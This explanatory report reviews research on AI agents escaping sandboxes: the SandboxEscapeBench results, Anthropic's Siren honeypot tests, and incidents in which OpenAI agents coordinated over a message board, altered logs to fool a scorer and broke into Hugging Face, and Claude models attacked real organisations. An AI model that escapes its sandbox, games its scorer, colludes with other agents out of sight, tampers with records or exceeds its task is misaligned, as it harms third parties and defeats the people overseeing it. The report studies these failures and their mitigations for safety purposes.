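| Kernel | Runs the operating system that the containers share | 6 |

An expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional with experience of container escapes would need, and two other experts largely agreed with the grades. Tasks at grades 1 and 2 take less than half an hour, and many of them reproduce common mistakes in setting up containers. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the hardest tasks take one to two hours. All the weaknesses in the tasks were already public.

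Each model made five attempts at every task, or 90 in total, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both escaped in about half their attempts. They did well on the easiest tasks, succeeded 40% of the time at grade 3, and never succeeded at grades 4 or 5. With only five attempts per task, chance can strongly affect the results. A model with a 30% chance of success on a task would fail all five attempts about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval for the grade 3 result runs from 26% to 56%.

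Smaller models escaped much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 got out in 18% of its attempts and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in 16%, mostly by exploiting the simplest set-up mistakes.

Even on this test, a low score may partly reflect reluctance, because Marchand and colleagues used a short prompt and didn't try to persuade reluctant models. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its attempts, while the older GPT-5 escaped in 50%. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened the newer model's skills as an agent, but it also seems to have been less willing. It refused four of the 18 tasks at the start, used language that resembled a refusal in about 46% of its attempts, and stopped early in 92% of its failures, whereas Opus 4.5 never stopped early.

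### More tokens and better models

Each doubling of the number of tokens a model could use raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For example, if a model escaped 30% of the time with 500,000 tokens and each doubling added five points, it would escape 40% of the time with 2 million.

Many attempts cost about a dollar each, so an attacker could keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one escape, for about $22. Repeated attempts would help less if they all failed for the same reason.

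The logarithmic trend averages over very different weaknesses. A model may make no progress on a given weakness until it has enough tokens to work through a long series of steps, so repeated failures on a small token budget don't show that the sandbox is safe from that model.

Marchand and colleagues also tried telling the models what the weakness was. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, this hint helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a lot, which suggests that finding the weakness was the main obstacle early on. With more tokens, the hint still helped Opus 4.5, roughly doubling its success rate on hard tasks, but GPT-5 did about as well without it. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings while searching for the weakness, and that the hint ended this search too soon.

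During development, models told to escape found four ways out that the designers had missed, which were in effect shortcuts around the escapes they were meant to make. The researchers closed these four, then checked the records of successful escapes for others. Most developers who put an agent in a container check their work less carefully than people who build sandboxes professionally.

The benchmark was hard for only a short time. Within two months of publishing it, the researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task in at least one of five attempts. Anthropic announced that model in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5.

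The longer attempts had a new problem, because models sometimes crashed the sandbox while trying to break out of it:

| Model | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

If Mythos Preview made all 90 attempts, it escaped in 76 of them (84%) and crashed the sandbox in the rest. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. That is reasonable, but an apparent ceiling on the hard tasks may then reflect fragile sandboxes more than the models' limits.

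The larger budget probably accounts for some of the improvement, so the comparison with Opus 4.5 isn't entirely fair. Still, once a model solves every task, the public benchmark is of little use for measuring stronger models. AISI keeps another set of tasks private.

The practical advice is fairly conventional. It is to set containers up carefully, install security updates, and avoid relying on a container alone. Marchand and colleagues cite guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a virtual machine is the minimum, with a container inside it as an extra layer.

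### Giving an agent ordinary work

Most agents are not told to escape their sandbox. Anthropic built Siren to find out what they do when escaping would merely be convenient. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that puts an agent in a deliberately weakened sandbox, gives it a routine task, and places something that would help with the task outside the sandbox.

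*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that there are 26 of these sandboxes. They include ordinary containers, virtual machines, and containers with gVisor, a program that stands between a container and the host's kernel. The bait may be a file, a password or an imitation of an internet service. The instructions may urge the agent to hurry or search widely, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or give it permission to use what is outside. As in SandboxEscapeBench, a second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first.

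Anthropic combined the sandboxes, tasks and kinds of pressure into more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faced the same ones. The company tested six models without the safeguards that come with its products.

Siren separates three outcomes: the agent reaches or tries to reach outside the sandbox, it uses something it finds there, or it uses what it finds in a way no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Anthropic calls the last outcome misaligned use.

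Suppose an agent has to find out why a nightly backup failed. It notices a gap in its sandbox and looks at a folder on the host, which counts as reaching outside. If it reads an error log there, it has also used something from outside, and it's debatable whether the task allowed that. If it takes an administrator's password from the folder and uses it to change another team's server, it has clearly gone beyond what the task allowed.

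| Model | Reached outside | Misaligned use | Misaligned use with all three mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | At least 25.8% | 25.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | At least 12.7% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models | 21% to 32% | 0.6% to 1.6% | 0% |

The lower limits for the older models follow from the definitions, since an agent can't misuse something outside the sandbox without first reaching it. Misaligned use fell at least eightfold from Mythos 5.1 to the newest models. But the newest models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, and they misused what they found in 2% to 8% of those cases.

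Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, mentions a separate test with more than 1,800 scenarios, in which Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time and Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1% of the time. Faisal doesn't say who ran the test, so it adds only a little support.

Whether reaching outside the sandbox is bad in itself depends on why the agent does it. A careful engineer who finds a gap in a sandbox may look through it before reporting it. But in a real system, even looking can expose private data or set off an alarm, and an agent that looks often will sometimes find something it might misuse. Counting only misaligned use would leave out these risks.

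### What makes agents reach outside

According to Faisal, removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most six percentage points. The instructions' scope mattered much more. Some versions granted a model wide powers over the computer, or asked for an exhaustive search and an account of it. Without such phrases, five of the six models reached outside less often, by between 23 and 26 points. This is a large effect, since the newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of cases overall.

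Pressure may have mattered less than authority because the agents were mostly trying to work out what their instructions allowed. A deadline makes the bait more useful but doesn't suggest that the agent may take it. An instruction to search everywhere can sound like permission to look outside the sandbox, even though its author meant only within it. This explanation works better for looking outside than for misaligned use, which by definition goes beyond any reasonable reading of the task.

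Anthropic similarly says that capable models often reach a goal by "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". The obvious remedy is to write those restrictions down. In Siren, a few sentences in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) named the type of sandbox and gave six rules about its boundary, including one that told the agent to stop and say so if it needed something it didn't have.

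A plain statement of the rules made the models between 68% and 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. The newest models went from doing so in at least 21% of cases to about 2% or fewer. That is a cut of roughly 90% or more, so the 68% figure must belong to one of the two older models. The statement seems to have worked better on the newer ones.

Telling agents the rules had mixed results in Kouremetis's and METR's tests of cheating. Siren's rules may have worked better because they described a boundary and gave the agent an acceptable way to stop. The Claude models' training may also have made them more responsive to such rules, and other developers' models may not be as responsive.

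Anthropic tested two further mitigations. One gave the agent a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, as an alternative to exploiting them or abandoning the task. This cut the rate of reaching outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. The other, called auto mode, checks each command against the user's intentions before it runs. With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, the models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of cases. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5, or about two scenarios out of 1,700.

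Even with zero cases in 1,700 scenarios, if the scenarios were a random sample of some larger set, the true rate in that set could be almost 0.2%. Unlike the other two mitigations, auto mode can block a command that the agent would otherwise have run. The effect of the rules alone is therefore better evidence about the model than the combined result, which shows how well the whole system behaves.

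### Better behaviour or better guesses

Anthropic isn't sure why its newer models do better, but training is one likely reason. Oscar O'Rahilly, who helped develop Siren, told WIRED that the company had added training on respecting boundaries, both in examples for the models to imitate and in reinforcement learning. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes this as a possible "driving factor". O'Rahilly also said the models reason about whether to give in to the temptation, which may help the smarter ones resist.

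Another possibility is that the newer models are better at recognizing a test. A useful password just outside a sandbox with a hole in it looks rather like bait. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's audits of its models. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% of those for Mythos 5.1, a judge found that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did.

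This increase is too small to explain the improvement on Siren by itself, assuming that a model never misuses anything when it recognizes a test and that both models recognized Siren as often as they recognized the audits. Under those assumptions, Mythos 5.1 misused what it found in 12.7% / 0.65, or about 19.5%, of the scenarios it didn't recognize. If Mythos 5.2 had behaved just as badly when it didn't recognize a test, its overall rate would have been 19.5% × 0.57, or about 11%. Its actual rate was at most 1.6%. For recognition alone to produce a rate that low, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognize about 92% of the scenarios.

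It might have done so, because Siren could be much easier to recognize than the audits. But the calculation shows that a modest rise in awareness isn't enough. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

It is disputed whether recognizing a test makes the results look better or worse than real behaviour. O'Rahilly told WIRED that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. If that applies to Siren, recognizing the test would make the results look worse.

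peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the opposite in a test of cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced together with Mythos 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

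These findings may not conflict. The added line told Fable 5.2 both that it was in a test and what the test measured, and knowing the purpose can matter more than knowing it is a test, as with the broken network relay. A model that believes nothing is real may also see no harm in looking outside the sandbox.

The models often reached outside the sandbox, which is some evidence that they didn't recognize Siren as a test from the start, because a model trying to impress its testers would probably have stayed inside. But a model might become suspicious only when it finds the bait. Such a model would reach outside but leave the bait alone, as the newest models usually did. Researchers could check this by finding the point in each run where the model first treats the situation as a test, and seeing whether models leave the bait alone just as often in runs where they never treat it as one.

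Peralice's other results suggest that a model can become better at leaving recognizable bait alone without becoming more honest everywhere else. Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10% of a set of baited tasks, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with an accidental flaw, and peralice judged that it took advantage of weak scorers about as often as Opus 5.5 did. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

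The training explanation has a similar weakness, because if the boundary training used scenarios much like Siren's, a good score may show only that the models learned to handle such scenarios. Such training might still make agents safer, but testing how well it generalizes would require unfamiliar kinds of sandbox and bait.

### Outside both tests

SandboxEscapeBench leaves out hardware side channels, because they require special equipment and precise timing that are hard to standardize. It also leaves out attempts to persuade the people in charge and escapes from full virtual machines, which both people and AI agents have achieved elsewhere. Nobody monitors the agent during the test, so it has no need to hide. Solving all 18 tasks therefore doesn't show that a model could escape a well-defended system. A model that fails them all might also succeed through a route the benchmark doesn't cover.

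Siren includes virtual machines, but Anthropic weakened them on purpose, so the results show what a model does when a sandbox has a gap, not whether it could make a gap in a sound one. Anthropic emphasizes that the results also don't show how often agents leave their sandboxes in real use. That depends on how often real sandboxes have gaps and how often there is something useful outside them.

Suppose one sandbox in 200 has a gap, one in 20 of those has something useful just outside, and an agent in that position reaches for it 30% of the time. That would happen about once in 13,000 sessions, or about 75 times a day on a service with a million daily sessions. The first two numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones, but the example shows how a 30% rate on Siren could mean a very low rate per session and still produce incidents every day.

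Records of work without planted bait provide a partial check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated review of recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside the company's sandbox tools, the review found no model that broke the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find models exploiting various mistakes in how people had set up the sandboxes, though none of this compromised an outside system. The review covered only tests, and it could find only what its monitors recognized.

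Anthropic also considers the misaligned behaviour in some real breaches unlikely in ordinary use, because the models had instructions to carry out cyberattacks. Siren's scenarios contain no such instructions, yet the newest models tested still tried to get out of the sandbox in at least a fifth of them.

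## Incident reports from laboratories and evaluators

In Siren, the researchers created the gap in the sandbox and chose what was outside it. The incidents that laboratories and evaluators report were unplanned. Nobody had left anything on purpose for the agents to find or asked them to study their surroundings.

The system card for OpenAI's o1 describes an early case from 2024. The target computer in a hacking exercise had failed to start. While looking for the fault, the model found that the computer hosting the test was misconfigured and used this to get the answer. Several later incidents also began with a broken task and an unintended way around it.

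ROME's developers reported that the model, which was trained to work as an agent, mined cryptocurrency on their computers during reinforcement learning and opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine. It had not been prompted to do either. The developers call these actions side effects of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning. They may be right, but mining cryptocurrency wouldn't obviously raise the score on a training task, so it is unclear what reward it brought.

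### An attack that began with impossible tasks

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models on *ExploitGym*. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to obtain a short secret text called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

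In its longer technical report, OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI didn't work out until July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one [(0.93/198) / (0.07/700)].

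Many of the unsolved tasks probably had no legitimate solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by *ExploitGym*'s creators that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well over the 198 that went unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or models had already produced some correct flags in ways the designers didn't intend.

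Agents with more tokens for reasoning were also more likely to join in. OpenAI had given some of them far more tokens than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. A larger budget gives an agent more time to find an opportunity, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning itself makes agents less scrupulous.

### Probing that training rewarded

The behaviour had started in training two months earlier. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get access through a shared service for installing software. The attempt failed but left a file in the service. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing data file left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own.

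Training also rewarded some agents for getting around the limits of their tasks. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set one. The agent explored its computer until it found that it could take full control, then changed the time and received a reward.

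These agents met all four conditions for learning to exploit their substrate, and they had access because of mistakes in the set-up. In a later review, OpenAI found that environment probing became more common during one of the training runs that led to the research model behind most of the attack. The probing included searching for hidden files or scoring code, inspecting network and system settings, and testing the limits of the tools. It was especially common when the expected tools or internet access didn't work.

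The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant in that run, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI suspects that this came from training in which agents are supposed to work together.

In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after heavy use by agents made it fail, which erased the agents' messages. Within a day of the tests restarting, agents were communicating again by a different method. If they had only learned a trick without understanding it, they would have needed further training to find a replacement, so they must have either retained something more general or worked out the idea again. There is evidence for both. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board existed, and thinks this made the idea of a second one more likely. But the agent that started the main board in July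 worked out the idea after noticing traces of other agents.

OpenAI says only that the reinforced probing may have contributed to the attack, and a review of past training can't show whether it did without a comparison run. Anthropic ran something closer to a controlled test, using a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident with exploits made easy so that the result would depend more on willingness than skill. After training on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other Claude models never did.

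That experiment used an artificially bad mix of tasks, which Anthropic says came from 80 of its real training environments, chosen because models had hacked them or could have. The company had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

### Research on the scorer

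Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agent that founded the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, because the specified flaw could never lead to the flag. It asked other agents for ideas. Within hours, they found a general way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.

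Submitting that flag would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked nothing else. But the agents also expected a model to read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They had found this check in *ExploitGym*'s paper and public code, which differed from OpenAI's version. They also had reason to expect it because, according to Wijk and colleagues, an agent would fail under their instructions if it used any approach other than exploiting the specified flaw.

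The agents had good reasons for their false belief, because their information was accurate for the public benchmark but not for the scorer they actually had. o3's search for stored answers was a similar mistake, but it wasted very little effort. The agents in July kept working for days to satisfy a check that didn't exist, with no effect on their scores.

An agent working alone has trouble testing its beliefs about its scorer, because the scorer starts after the agent has finished. OpenAI's agents could get around this by arranging for information about the scorer to reach the message board after their own runs had ended, so that other agents could use it. After many failures, one such experiment revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

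These experiments could ruin the score of the agent that ran them. The agent that first proposed them eventually abandoned its own riskier version, reasoning that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and that the risk of failure might be over 20%. Cohen's second assumption, that an agent runs a test when the expected benefit outweighs the downsides, describes this decision well.

That description fits other agents less well, because they accepted being worse off to help the rest. One agent with a large budget coordinated much of the work and had others recruit agents that were nearly out of budget and so had less to lose. A recruit that still had plenty of budget was reluctant at first, but it thought it had already spoiled its chances by seeing a flag it hadn't earned. It concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

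The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received.

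In their written reasoning, the agents nearly always described this as a way to fool the automated scorer, and very rarely as a way to deceive people. They made little effort to alter the reasoning itself, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. This may be because they had a detailed but incomplete picture of how someone might check their work.

Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. Some refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. But in all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a person, and no agent alerted anyone.

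### Two explanations of the attack

OpenAI says a primary driver of the incident was agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think that learning how the scorer worked mattered more. They had a model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited solutions or records of other agents' runs. When the model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

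Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the investigators as saying that agents attacked mainly "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it". The timing supports this explanation, because when they attacked, the agents could already produce any flag they wanted, and many were confident that their own tasks had no legitimate solution.

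But the two motives overlap, because a record of someone else's run might contain both a solution and the scorer's response to it. OpenAI's own account includes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, because of what they expected the scorer to check. The disagreement is therefore mostly about emphasis, but it still matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to find out how it will be judged.

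| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Training from May, the attack, and the response | Almost entirely July 7 to 13 |
| Evidence | Automated review of millions of training and test runs | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board |
| Emphasis | Agents looking up solutions | Agents learning about the scorer |
| Main weakness | A company investigating its own models | Six days of work, with data supplied by OpenAI |

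OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitors before it reviewed the earlier runs. The changes make the monitors better at finding behaviour like the July attack, but possibly no better at finding other misbehaviour. Forlini also points out that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents. The omission is significant because the instructions seem to have encouraged the false belief about the scorer, and outsiders can't tell how strongly.

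The independent investigators took no payment, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. But their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and they couldn't question the research model. There was so much material that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although it was one of the models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They didn't check the labels for the 100 agents in detail, so the 60% and 30% are rough.

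### Models that took the internet for a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents. The review had missed some runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for a model to read, and the model found no other case as severe.

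All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. Each prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts said which systems were off limits. When the models got stuck, they attacked real organisations.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | What stopped it when Anthropic replayed the run |
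|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Part of a simulated internet | A flat statement that the system was real |
| Internal research model | Broke into systems unrelated to its task | Part of a sealed replica of the internet | A sentence in its own reasoning that the system was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access |
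| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another organisation's computer | Part of the exercise | No replay |

At the end of August, Anthropic named two problems behind the first three incidents. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. The other was "motivated reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way allows one to continue. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic called the second problem "biased reasoning".

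The best evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result the original had received, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, at 66% against 31%, over the period when it was trying to decide whether the internet was real.

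This comparison is somewhat unfair to the original models, which had good reason to expect a simulation. Nobody had told the copies that they were in one, and they were answering a direct question. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, and each new clue is twice as likely to appear if they are real. Seven independent clues would multiply the odds that they are real by 2⁷ = 128, raising the probability from 1% to about 56%. A firm starting belief can therefore justify ignoring the first few clues, but not hundreds. Mythos 5 also never tested its assumption systematically, while the other model ran tests and misread the results.

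Anthropic then replayed parts of the runs with changes. In some replays, researchers added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model said the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Telling the model outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

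Mythos 5 could detect that it might be attacking a real system and still carry on. Its recent actions seem to have been part of the reason. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task made it stop 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, that it had authorization. When researchers interrupted a replay and asked, 89% of the time it said the company was real, and 75% of the time it said it had authorization. More evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it attacked. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced how often it engaged with the target from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading.

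The internal research model stopped on its own when it recognized the name of a real company, which Anthropic initially treated as an encouraging sign. In replays from that point, however, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its stopping in the original run was mostly luck.

Anthropic also used tools meant to interpret a model's internal activity, and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. The company considers these results inconclusive. Language models graded most of the answers in its experiments, and people could check only some of them. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

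### Configuration errors or model failures

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". One argument for this view is that if the connection had been closed, as everyone intended, none of the models could have reached a real organisation. The testers had also given the models false information about their surroundings.

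The early version of Opus 4.6 fits this description best. It accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that the task had become impossible, and tried to end the run. The command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it broke into someone else's computer.

By September, Anthropic had withdrawn the July explanation, saying it relied too heavily on the models' statements about their own beliefs. Comparisons between models support the withdrawal. In a simulated hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. If the configuration alone explained the behaviour, these rates would be similar. The absolute rates are less informative, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models and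 some of them correctly suspected a simulation.

Other incidents fit the explanation less well. OpenAI's agents had to use previously unknown software flaws to break through their isolation, though they got that far partly because the company let them all use the same service. In a July 2026 AISI test, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic says the institute had connected its model to the internet on purpose. Another incident, which OpenAI reported in August 2026, came from an ordinary web-building task rather than a hacking exercise.

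The system prompt and harness can nevertheless make a large difference. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on *ExploitGym*. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the system prompt and harness from OpenAI's products instead of the minimal ones used for research. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and its use of "could" suggests that the drop isn't always so large.

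The remaining risk also depends on the starting rate. If half of all agents compromised something under research settings, a 100-fold drop would leave 50 out of every 10,000. One of those 50 could leave a message for the others to find.

Several separate changes would each have prevented some of the harm, so there is no need to choose between the two explanations. Anthropic showed this in one set of replays with its internal research model, which it told could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With the same weights and an equally open network, the model then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone. Siren's rules also gave agents an acceptable way to stop.

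Anthropic now also advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as telling a model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access. If a model finds internet access after being told it has none, the testers' other statements become doubtful too. An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network. The same advice might have helped OpenAI, which warned its agents about scoring but used a scorer that didn't enforce the warning.

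### Why the reports don't give rates

The number of incidents per run depends heavily on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. All four involved seven runs out of roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The models hadn't become any safer between the two searches. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible.

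AISI's incident has a more meaningful denominator, the 122 runs of one challenge. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that challenge and that mix of models would probably lie between 4% and 15%. But AISI looked closely at this challenge because its security team had noticed something wrong, so the figure is weak evidence about other challenges.

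The Hugging Face incident shows why runs may not be independent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority. But over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Most were responding to the same few discoveries, so counting them as hundreds of separate decisions to attack a company would be misleading, though so would counting them as a single decision.

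Investigators also have to notice an incident before they can count it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the first message board, and in June a security alert led staff to an *ExploitGym* run that was using the same board. They decided they didn't need to stop the run. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact hadn't detected the intrusions.

One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A search for incidents that relies on such a monitor will tend to miss the models that are best at explaining away their actions.

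Calculating a rate would also require counting the agents that could have left their sandbox but didn't, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports don't include that number.
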